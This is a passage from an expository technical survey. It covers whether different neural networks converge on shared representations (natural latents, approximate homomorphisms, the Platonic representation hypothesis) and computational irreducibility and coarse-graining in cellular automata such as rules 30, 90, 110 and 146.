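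Checking single transitions would let a developer concentrate on the steps that matter most, such as logging in before a task on a website. Rare transitions remain difficult to check. If a transition has a probability of 0.01, the error can still be about half the true value with a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.01. Lu and colleagues' main algorithm also takes the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent against an environment the developer already understands but cannot certify what the agent has learned about an unfamiliar one.

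## Do different learners arrive at the same summary?

If many separately trained networks form the same summary of a process, the summary is less likely to be an accident of one network's starting weights. Evidence about one network's reliability is then also evidence about the others. But agreement does not make a summary correct, since ten networks trained on the same faulty street map would agree on a street that does not exist. Networks can also share a mistake because they learn in the same way. For example, the networks in Shai and colleagues' study at first treated related parts of a process as unrelated.

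Causal states are unique, which is one reason to expect different learners to agree, but trained networks predict imperfectly and need not keep the smallest summary. Theorists have therefore recently looked for conditions under which different models must still have something in common.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities for two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice wants a latent that she could compute from Bob's, whichever one he uses. A natural latent meets two conditions:

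- *Mediation:* given the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other.
- *Redundancy:* one can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Any region large enough to measure gives almost the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of a distant one.

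Another example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose we toss it 2,000 times, and let the parts be the first and second 1,000 tosses. Single tosses would be a poor choice of parts because one toss reveals little about the bias. Given the exact bias, the two halves are independent. Each half gives an estimate of the bias with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

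No finite number of tosses reveals the exact bias, so we have to round it before measuring the remaining uncertainty in bits. Recording the bias to the nearest tenth takes about 3.4 bits, and seeing either half of the tosses leaves only about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value. But rounding weakens mediation. If the rounded bias is 0.5 and the first half contains 540 heads, the second half will probably contain more than 500 too. The halves share about 3.9 bits of information, and still share about 0.9 bits once we know the rounded bias. Finer rounding reduces this remainder but makes the rounded value harder to recover from either half.

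### When one model's variables translate into another's

The central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can compute her latent from either part, and she must always get the same result. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's.

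If Bob's latent is natural too, he can also compute his from Alice's, and the two are the same variable under different names. Wentworth and Lorell prove that no weaker conditions would guarantee that Alice can compute her latent from Bob's. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, so Alice must be able to compute hers from either.

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into parts and on the joint probabilities of those parts. Bob's latent must also account for all the dependence between them. If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most

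ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits

where ε₁ is the information that the parts still share given Bob's latent, and ε₂ is the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent given one part.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this to the coin, where Bob's latent is the exact bias and Alice's is whether most of the first 1,000 tosses were heads. Knowing the second 1,000 tosses leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so knowing the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to 0.5.

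Natural latents do not always exist, as the processes from earlier sections show. A causal state can be computed from the past, and it makes the past and future independent. It is a natural latent between them only if it can also be recovered from the future, which is possible for the even process but not for the golden mean process. A second model of the golden mean process could use the next symbol as its latent instead of the last. Either symbol makes the past and future independent, but a next symbol of 1 can follow a 0 or a 1, so it doesn't determine the last symbol. This is consistent with the uniqueness of causal states, which applies only to summaries computed from the past.

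Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to represent natural latents where they exist, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. The argument is plausible, but they do not prove that training finds such variables. The theorem also does not show that a variable like temperature follows a rule of its own over time.

### Convergence when predictions differ slightly

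Two trained networks rarely give exactly the same probabilities. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks whether transducers that behave almost alike must also have a similar internal structure. A homomorphism maps one transducer's states to another's and preserves the probabilities of the next output and next state. An approximate homomorphism allows these probabilities to differ by a total variation distance of at most δ. The results differ for three kinds of transducer.

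*Ordinary transducers need not converge.* One simple process has exact models with so little in common that no single transducer can stand in for all of them with δ below 1/2.

*The smallest linear transducers converge.* Linear transducers can use quasi-probabilities, which may be negative. If a process has a finite linear model, the smallest linear models of all sufficiently similar processes map to its own smallest model with an error of at most 2Γε. Here ε is the distance between the processes and Γ is a constant that depends on the process. The main theorem measures ε over action sequences of every length, which is a strict condition because small one-step errors add up. Cifuentes notes that similar results hold for other choices of distance.

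*Predictive transducers converge under a stricter condition.* Their hidden states contain no information about the future beyond what the observed past provides, and the smallest predictive transducer of a process is its epsilon-transducer. Two processes can almost always behave alike but differ completely after some rare history, so their epsilon-transducers can differ too. Cifuentes proves that the transducers converge if the two processes allow the same histories and their predictions are close after every history, however rare. The largest difference between their predictions must be less than half the smallest difference between any two predictive states of the target process.

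Training minimises an average loss, so two networks can have almost the same loss and still have different summaries after unusual pasts.

These theorems apply to neural networks only if the networks contain such transducers. Transformers and recurrent networks share a belief geometry on small processes, which is some evidence that they do, at least when there are no actions. Cifuentes predicts that a linear map should translate between the representations of networks trained on similar data. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that such a match can be nearly trivial on a finite sample. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, for example, a linear map can usually match two unrelated sets of vectors exactly. A test of the prediction therefore needs inputs that weren't used to fit the map.

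### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's theory that physical objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

In one of their main tests, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision network turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to its image and the ten captions nearest to its caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both sets. More capable language models overlapped more with the vision networks.

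In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that a network's size alone can raise some similarity scores. For the same number of inputs, longer vectors produce more chance similarity, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions and recalculated the best match, then counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled captions rarely exceeded.

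Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common score that compares all the inputs at once. It stayed near 0.85 for nearest-neighbour overlap. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the other scores are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. For each representation, it connects all the inputs using the links with the smallest total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that the two trees share.

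This score also rose with model size. You and colleagues then required the lengths of shared links to agree, so strictly that a 1% difference cut a link's weight to 37%. Only about 6% of the agreement remained on either the local or the global score, and the rise with model size weakened. The result supports the distinction between relationships and distances, but it is weaker evidence of global agreement, because at least half of the links in a minimum spanning tree connect an input to its nearest neighbour.

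*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8% when the collection grew from 1,024 pairs of images and captions to 15 million. In a small collection, both networks may match a photograph of a car with the only other car available. In a large one, the vision network may choose a car in the same pose, while the language model may choose a caption about the same make of car. Two vision networks, or two language models, still overlapped by 35% to 62% in the larger collections.

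Overlap between vision and language remained stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. The networks therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues probably measured agreement on broad categories too.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on benchmarks closer to predicting text.

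### The world, or shared data and design?

Networks could converge because the world has a structure that any good predictor must capture, or because developers train similar networks on similar data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) criticises inferring a single underlying reality from observed convergence. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites proofs that representations converge when training reaches the best possible solution and the data come from a suitable process, but real training may meet neither condition.

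In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues trained pairs of small networks and varied the share of training examples that both networks saw. More overlap generally made their representations more similar. In a separate experiment, both networks saw the same images of a digit and a coloured shape, but learned to label different sets of features. Their representations became more similar as these sets overlapped more. Both shared data and shared tasks can cause convergence. The two networks in each pair always had the same architecture, so these experiments don't measure the effect of architecture.

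Architecture may also matter. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's architectural family predicted similarity better than its developer or data source did. Related concepts clustered reliably in three of the four models tested, but disguised synonyms did so in only one. This suggests the models share statistics about which words occur together more than a deeper representation of meaning. The sample is small, and models with similar architectures may also have similar training data.

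Models can also be similar in behaviour but not in their representations, or the reverse. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small image classifiers with different training histories reached matching accuracy, but their representations still differed after 50,000 updates of shared training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems and reports that their representations were similar but their reasoning differed. A high similarity score between two models is therefore not enough to assume that a reliability test for one will work on the other.

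Comparing a vision network with a language network reduces the influence of shared data, because the two learn from different kinds of input. But the images and text often both come from the internet, and Koepke and colleagues would expect the networks to match on broad categories for that reason alone. The small artificial processes provide better evidence that the world can cause convergence, because researchers can check whether the networks match the correct belief states as well as one another.

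## What is computational irreducibility, and what has been proved about it?

A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its later states with much less work than running the process. Predicting such a process can take a long computation even with complete information, such as the rule and first row of a cellular automaton.

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argued that many physical processes are computationally irreducible. Physicists can find a shortcut, such as a formula for a planet's orbit, when their calculations are more sophisticated than anything the planet does. But Wolfram expected that no physical system, including any computer, can compute more than a general-purpose computer can. If a process can itself act as a general-purpose computer, then no system predicting it would be more sophisticated, and there would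 be no shortcut. Wolfram wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

### Why "no shortcut" is hard to define

Wolfram's wording doesn't specify which machine makes the prediction. Computer scientists usually count steps on a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of checking whether a string of n letters reads the same in both directions. This takes about n² steps with one tape but about n with two. So whether a process can be predicted faster than it runs could depend on the machine used to predict it.

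It is also unclear how much faster a method has to be to count as a shortcut. In an elementary cellular automaton, the values of eight neighbouring cells eight steps from now depend on only 24 cells in the present row. A program can compute all 2²⁴ cases (about 17 million) in advance and then look up the results. Each lookup replaces 64 cell updates, and this works for all 256 rules. If a fixed factor like this counted as a shortcut, no cellular automaton would be irreducible. A useful definition also has to cover every number of steps, because the fastest program for any single row just prints that row.

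Finally, questions about the same process can differ in difficulty. One might want to know a whole row, the value of a single cell, the share of cells that are 1, or whether a pattern ever dies out.

### A formal definition

Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility for a function f(n), which could be the nth row of a cellular automaton. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest step-by-step program takes to reach f(n), where a step-by-step program produces f(1), f(2) and so on in order. The function is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n meets two conditions:

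- On its way to f(n), it produces data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ₋₁ in order.
- One fixed procedure recovers each f(i) from rᵢ, in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(i)/i, the average time per step.

The definition allows for recovered data because a program could avoid the original states without saving any work. For example, a program that ran a cellular automaton with all the 0s and 1s swapped would not produce the original rows, but it would still compute every step.

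Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute an irreducible function faster than step-by-step computation by more than a constant factor. We can modify any program that computes f(n) so that it recovers f(i) each time it produces rᵢ. The modified program computes f step by step, and the recoveries add almost nothing to its running time. Since no step-by-step program is substantially faster than T(n), the original program can't be either.

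It is hard to show that anything meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye left this open for every explicit example, but suggested candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the prime numbers and the powers of 2 written in decimal.

The powers of 2 look like a poor candidate for irreducibility, because one can compute 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ with 19 squarings and six doublings, while a step-by-step program has to produce a million numbers totalling about 150 billion digits. In binary, the same number is a 1 followed by a million 0s. The work a prediction takes can therefore depend on how one writes the answer, and *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites earlier work that reached a similar conclusion about irreducibility.

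### Rule 90 has a shortcut, and rule 30 may not

Under rule 90, each cell becomes the XOR of its two neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Write cᵢ for the present value of cell i and ⊕ for XOR. After one step the cell's value is

cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cᵢ₊₁

and after two steps it is

(cᵢ₋₂ ⊕ cᵢ) ⊕ (cᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₊₂) = cᵢ₋₂ ⊕ cᵢ₊₂

The middle cell appears twice and cancels out, so two steps of rule 90 are the same as one step with the neighbours twice as far away. Doubling again gives four steps in one pass, using the cells four places to either side, and in general one pass can cover 2ᵐ steps.

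To go forward a million steps, we write the number as a sum of powers of 2:

1,000,000 = 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64

Seven passes along the row are enough. To find only one cell, we can XOR 128 cells in the starting row. Finding the same cell by ordinary simulation takes about a trillion updates.

Rule 30 looks only slightly different. A cell's new value is

left ⊕ (centre OR right)

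where OR gives 1 if at least one of the two cells is 1. The OR prevents the cancellation, so two steps of rule 30 don't reduce to a wider version of one step. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. Its irreducibility is a conjecture, based on its appearance and on the failure to find a shortcut.

Even so, some questions about rule 30 are easy. Suppose we choose every cell of the starting row by a fair coin flip. If we work from right to left, each new cell is the XOR of a fresh coin flip (the old cell to its left) with a value that depends only on cells further right. XOR with a fresh fair coin flip always gives a fair result, so the new row is also a row of independent fair coin flips, and so is every later row. We can therefore predict without running the rule that about half the cells will be 1 after a trillion steps, although we can't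 use this argument to predict which ones.

### Chaos, randomness and undecidability

Irreducibility is easy to confuse with three other obstacles to prediction.

| Obstacle | Why prediction fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Small errors in the starting state grow | The map x → 4x(1 − x) |
| Randomness | New chance events affect the future | A fair coin |
| Undecidability | No program answers the question for every starting state | Whether a certain pattern ever appears under rule 110 |
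| Irreducibility | Finding the answer takes about as much work as running the process | Rule 30, if the conjecture is right |

A chaotic process can have a shortcut. In the map x → 4x(1 − x), write the starting value as x = sin²θ. Since 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle, and the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). This formula goes straight to any step, but an error in θ doubles at every step too, and after 50 steps it is about 10¹⁵ times as large. Under rule 30, by contrast, we can know the starting row exactly, because each cell is either 0 or 1. The remaining problem is the computation. (A later section covers the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast errors grow in chaotic systems.)

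In the table, "randomness" means real chance, which no amount of computation can remove. A process can look random without involving chance. For example, rule 90 produces random-looking patterns from a disordered start, but the shortcut above still applies to it.

A process can also be easy to compress but hard to compute. After a million steps from a single 1, a row of rule 30 spans about two million cells, yet the rule, the start and the number of steps describe it completely. The row therefore has very low algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a separate measure, logical depth, which is roughly the shortest program's running time. Zwirn and Delahaye considered defining irreducibility as steadily growing depth but rejected this because, if each f(n) is a single bit, no individual value can be deep, although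 finding the right bit for a given n may still take a long computation.

Undecidability concerns questions with no time limit. Small patterns called gliders travel along the row under rule 110, and *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) describes one undecidable question about them, which is whether a particular kind of glider will ever appear. Running the rule will eventually show the glider if it does appear, but no finite run can establish that it never will. Whether it appears within a million steps can be settled by running the rule for a million steps.

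On a finite grid, every question of this kind is decidable, though the answer may take far too long to find. For example, a ring of 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows, so it must begin to repeat itself within about 10³⁰ steps.

### What a universal process can and cannot prove

No program can predict every other program's yes-or-no answer in less time than that program takes. The proof needs no unproved assumption. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer, which would make the prediction wrong. *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023) describes a version of this argument by the physicist Seth Lloyd, who applied it to agents that make decisions. Zwirn and Delahaye give a related result for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. No improvement in its design can speed it up by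 much more than a factor of (log n)².

These results apply to methods that must work for every program. They don't show that any particular process lacks a shortcut, so the next question is which processes are as general as a universal machine.

Rule 110 is one. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal, meaning that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a computer can. His proof shows that rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, which works on a string of bits using a fixed list of shorter strings:

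1. Remove the first bit of the main string.
2. If that bit was a 1, add the current string from the list to the end. If it was a 0, add nothing.
3. Move to the next string in the list, returning to the top after the last one.

For example, if the list is (011, 0) and the main string is 10, the first step gives 0011 and the second gives 011. Such systems can imitate any Turing machine. In rule 110, gliders represent the bits, and their collisions remove and add bits.

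The universality of rule 110 does not imply that computing a later row requires simulating each step in sequence, although *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers this. Universality means that for any given computation, some starting row eventually carries it out, but this might take so many steps that a direct calculation would be far quicker. *Book Review*, a review of *A New Kind of Science*, made a similar point about the problem of finding a starting row that leads to a chosen final row. Showing that this problem is hard would require rule 110 to imitate Turing machines efficiently.

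### P-completeness

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved the stronger result that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Predicting a cellular automaton for t steps is in P because a computer can simulate it. According to *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, predicting a single cell of a one-dimensional automaton this way takes about t² steps on an ordinary computer, or about t on a parallel one that updates many cells at once.

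A smaller class, NC, contains the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. The number of processors may grow as a power of the input size, but the time may grow only as a power of its logarithm. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, and the square of that is about 400, so such a method might predict a million steps in hundreds of rounds. Predicting rule 90 is in NC because a parallel computer can compute all the cells in each pass at the same time.

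A problem in P is P-complete if one can translate every other problem in P into it using very little memory. To prove that predicting a process is P-complete, researchers usually build a logic circuit into the starting state, so that predicting the process means working out what the circuit does. If a method in NC could predict rule 110, the translation would put every problem in P into NC as well. Rule 110 therefore has no shortcut of this very fast kind unless NC = P. Most computer scientists believe that NC ≠ P, meaning that some problems in P are inherently sequential, but nobody has proved it.

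Even with that assumption, P-completeness is weaker than irreducibility. It applies to the hardest starting rows and does not show how many rows are hard. It also allows smaller shortcuts, such as a parallel method that takes √t rounds, or 1,000 rounds for a million steps. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* rules out anything much faster than √t for lattice gases, which are grid models of fluids, but only under a related unproved assumption.

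Predicting a cellular automaton can be P-complete even when there is a much faster way to do it than running the automaton. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs such an automaton, which takes nᵏ steps to reproduce n steps of a Turing machine. If k is 3, a million steps of the automaton correspond to only 100 steps of the machine, so anyone who recognised the machine could run it directly and save almost all the work.

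### Does irreducibility make a process unpredictable?

Some philosophers use irreducibility to define emergence. On their account, a phenomenon is emergent if it follows from the behaviour of its parts, but no observer could predict it except by simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, objects that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the strictest possible standards. He considers several readings of Wolfram's claim:

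- *The process is undecidable.* This rules out a single method that works for every starting state, but different methods could cover many of them.
- *No method has a lower order of growth.* This compares methods only as the number of steps tends to infinity. One method can still be faster than another over any number of steps that matters in practice.
- *Prediction is NP-hard,* which makes it at least as hard as problems such as finding the shortest route through many towns. No known method solves these exactly in a reasonable time for large inputs, but there are fast methods that give good approximate answers.

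He argues that scientific prediction is a matter of degree. Weather forecasters use the Brier score, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 2 for forecasts that are always certain and always wrong. A forecaster who is right about rain on 60% of days scores 0.48 if they claim 60% confidence each day, but 0.66 if they claim 90%. Nobody dismisses the first forecaster for scoring above 0. If a phenomenon counts as emergent whenever it can't be predicted perfectly, then every natural phenomenon is emergent. But if approximate predictions count, an irreducible process may still be predictable, so irreducibility no longer guarantees emergence.

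The argument shows that "irreducible" doesn't imply "unpredictable", but it doesn't show that a useful approximation exists in any given case. A cell under rule 30 is either 0 or 1, so a prediction of its value can't be nearly correct in the way that a temperature forecast half a degree out can. A forecaster who gives every cell a 50% chance of being 1 gets a Brier score of 0.5, and accepting graded predictions doesn't provide a way to improve on that score with little computation.

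Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, goes further and argues that irreducibility depends on the level of description. The motion of individual air molecules is extremely complicated, yet the pressure, volume and temperature of the air obey a simple law, pV = nRT. He concludes that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables". The gas law is good evidence against the claim in *A New Kind of Science* that almost no behaviour that seems complex can have an easy theory, but it can't predict where one molecule will be in a minute. The 1985 paper had already noted that simpler computations may answer some questions about an irreducible system. The next section looks at how to find such computations by coarse-graining.

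### Must a predictor contain a copy of the process?

Krumm and Müller propose a stronger property than irreducibility, which they call computational sourcehood. They illustrate it with a cook named John, whose choice of breakfast each morning depends partly on his memories. The night before, someone scans John and his apartment in perfect detail, loads the data onto a computer, locks the computer in a safe and leaves it to calculate what he will make. Krumm and Müller ask whether the computer, however long it takes, could get the right answer without reproducing the thoughts that led to John's choice.

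Krumm and Müller call a process the source of its outputs if any successful prediction must typically include a nearly exact, step-by-step copy of everything relevant in the process. Besides the fast methods that irreducibility rules out, sourcehood rules out slow ones that reach the answer by an unrelated route. They conjecture that many processes have this property, and hope that it captures something about free agency that irreducibility does not.

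There must be exceptions. An earlier version of the paper, *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), describes a machine that calculates an enormous prime number and then stops without printing anything. A predictor that recognises the machine can skip the calculation.

A harder problem is to say when a predictor contains a copy. One could require a procedure that reads the state of the process from the state of the predictor, but it matters what the procedure may do:

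- If it may do any amount of computing, it can run the process itself. A predictor that only stored the starting state and counted the steps would then qualify as a complete simulation.
- If it may use only simple operations, it will miss some real simulations. Krumm and Müller sketch a machine that runs another machine step by step but keeps nearly all of that machine's memory encrypted.

Probes of neural networks raise a similar difficulty, because a powerful enough probe could compute an Othello board from the list of moves alone. Krumm and Müller suggest allowing only procedures that preserve structure, so that a small change in the process corresponds to a small change in the predictor. They have no general definition of "small", and the conjecture remains unproved.

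## When does a coarse description follow a rule of its own?

Coarse-graining means replacing a detailed state with a less detailed one, as the gas law does when it describes a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature instead of its molecules. A coarse description is closed if its present state predicts its next state as well as the full detail would. We can run a closed description without tracking the detail, and it may have a shortcut even if the detailed process has none.

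### Merging states in a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Suppose a chain has states a, b and c, and we want to treat b and c as one state. If b and c each move to a with probability 0.3, the merged process is a Markov chain with two states, because knowing whether the chain is in b or c doesn't help predict a move to a. The probabilities of moving between b and c don't matter. A chain is lumpable if it remains a Markov chain after such a merger. It is enough that all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups.

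Now suppose that the chain moves from b to a with probability 0.1 and from c to a with probability 0.5. When it leaves a, it is equally likely to go to b or c, and it stays there until it returns to a.

| Steps spent in the merged state | Probability that the state is b | Probability that a comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| very many | 1.00 | 0.10 |

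The chain tends to leave c sooner than b, so a long stay in the merged state is evidence that the chain is in b. An observer who sees only the merged state therefore has to count the steps spent there. The merged process has infinitely many causal states, while the original chain has three, so discarding detail has made the process harder to summarise.

### The condition for cellular automata

Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, set a similar test for cellular automata in 2004. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a table P, called a projection, to give each block one coarse value. The projection works if there is a coarse rule g such that

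P(fᴺ(x)) = g(P(x))

for every starting row x, where fᴺ stands for N steps of the original rule. Running the original rule for N steps and then projecting must give the same coarse row as projecting first and then running the coarse rule once. In N steps a cell can influence only cells up to N places away, so the new value of a block depends only on that block and its two neighbours.

To check a projection, one takes every possible set of three neighbouring blocks, runs the rule for N steps and projects the middle block. The projection fails if two sets have the same three coarse values but give different results. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement because they saw no natural way to define an approximate solution for cells that are either 0 or 1.

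Their best-known example is rule 146, a class 3 rule whose patterns look random. A cell becomes 1 if its neighbourhood is 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Each block has three cells and counts as black only if all three are 1.

We can find the coarse rule by asking how three neighbouring 1s can arise. The leftmost of them had one of three neighbourhoods:

- If it was 001, the next neighbourhood begins with 01 and produces a 0.
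- If it was 100, the next must be 001 to produce a 1, and the one after that begins with 01 and produces a 0.
- If it was 111, the next two must also be 111, because 110 produces a 0.

Three 1s in a row can therefore come only from five 1s in a row. By the same argument, five come only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black at the start, which is rule 128.

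Blocks of two cells don't work with the same kind of projection. The rows 001100 and 011100 both project to white, black, white. But after two steps of rule 146, the middle pair is 11 in the first case and 00 in the second, so no coarse rule can give the correct result for both.

The coarse description saves work in two ways. One update of a coarse cell replaces nine updates of single cells, and rule 128 also lets us skip the intermediate steps. To find out whether a block will be black after 300 steps, we only need to check whether the 603 cells centred on it all start as 1.

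The prediction is informative only for some starting rows. If a fair coin flip sets each cell in the starting row, the chance that a given block is black is 1 in 8 at the start, 1 in 512 after three steps and 1 in 32,768 after six. From then on, the coarse row is almost entirely white, while the detailed row still looks random. The coarse rule is more useful when the row starts with long runs of 1s, because it predicts exactly how they shrink.

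### Which rules have a coarse description?

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, including members of all four of Wolfram's classes. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the rules obtained from them by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both.

The coarse rule never looked more complex than the original. Some rules coarse-grain to themselves. One is rule 90, in which each cell becomes the XOR of its neighbours. Replacing each pair of cells with the XOR of their values gives a coarse row that also follows rule 90.

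A search of this kind quickly becomes expensive. For coarse cells with two values, there are 2 to the power 2ᴺ possible projections, which is 65,536 for blocks of four cells and about 3 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Israeli and Goldenfeld checked all of them only up to blocks of four. They also used a second method that allows more coarse values:

1. Choose two block values and merge them.
2. If the merger makes two results disagree, merge those results too.
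3. Repeat until no disagreement is left. If everything has merged into a single value, the attempt has failed.

Trying every starting pair in this way finds a projection for a given block size whenever one exists.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another. Their program fills in the projection one block value at a time and discards a partial projection as soon as two results conflict, which let them search all block sizes up to seven on a laptop. They found 56 new coarse-grainings with blocks of five or six cells, and no new pairs of rules with blocks of seven.

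Most of these new coarse-grainings carry little information. In 32 of them, the coarse rule is either 0 or 255, both of which make every cell the same after one step. In another 12, it is rule 204, which leaves every cell unchanged.

Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, had also searched blocks of up to seven cells. According to Song and Grochow, this algorithm looked for any coarse-graining of a given rule instead of one that leads to a chosen coarse rule. Song and Grochow still listed the 16 exceptions as an open problem and knew of no general method for proving that a coarse-graining does not exist.

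Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had simply lacked the computing power to find coarse-grainings for these rules. But we can rule out the easiest kind, a reduction to rule 0, at every block size. That reduction requires a block that the rule never produces. In all 16 rules, a cell's new value is the XOR of one outer neighbour with a function of the other two cells, so the previous section's coin-flip argument for rule 30 applies to them all. A random row stays random, so every possible block keeps occurring.

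The list of exceptions is also a poor guide to which processes are hard to predict. It includes rule 154, which belongs to class 2, but not rule 110, which is universal. It also includes rule 30, even though about half of that rule's cells will be 1 at any later time if the starting row is random. The search misses this prediction because it covers only exact rules that relate neighbouring blocks and hold for every starting row.

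### Detail that never matters and detail that matters only below the coarse scale

One of the two kinds of detail that a coarse-graining can leave out has no effect on the long-term behaviour of the process. Israeli and Goldenfeld call this detail irrelevant. Under rule 146, some blocks of six cells differ at first but lead to the same row after a few steps. Merging such blocks reduces the 64 possible values to 62. With blocks of 11 cells, merging can remove 652 of the 2,048 values.

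Relevant detail affects the future of the process, but a coarse description can still leave it out if the effect never reaches the coarse scale. In the reduction of rule 146 to rule 128, all blocks other than 111 count as white. When Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one white block with another, the difference between the two detailed histories spread without limit, but the coarse histories stayed identical.

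Suppose a system can settle into one of two repeating cycles. Once it has settled, most of the detail about where it started no longer matters. If it instead settles into one of two regions where it moves chaotically, small differences in the starting state keep affecting its exact path. A coarse description can still predict which region the system stays in, but not the path it takes.

Removing only irrelevant detail leaves a process just as complex, because the coarse version still has to reproduce all of the process's long-term behaviour. A complex rule can become simple only by losing relevant detail, so whether the simplification is acceptable depends on the questions someone wants to answer. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the choice of projection is partly subjective, because the observer chooses among the projections that work for the system.

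### Coarse descriptions that are nearly empty

Two coarse descriptions of any process are always closed. One keeps all the detail, and the other gives every state the same value. Israeli and Goldenfeld excluded both, but some of the coarse-grainings they accepted are almost as uninformative as the second.

Rule 110 never produces the block 01010. Only the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 000 produce a 0, and checking the possibilities shows that 010 can come only from the cells 11100. For the next output to be a 1, the next cell must be a 1. The neighbourhood after that then begins with 01, which always produces a 1, but the last cell of the block must be a 0. If we project 01010 to black and every other block of five cells to white, the coarse row is white from the first step onward, so it follows rule 0. This coarse description is correct, but it predicts only that 01010 will not appear.

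Rule 110 has other coarse-grainings that keep more information, but they remove only irrelevant detail. With blocks of 12 cells, for example, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible block values. This saves a constant factor at each block size but does not make the process simple.

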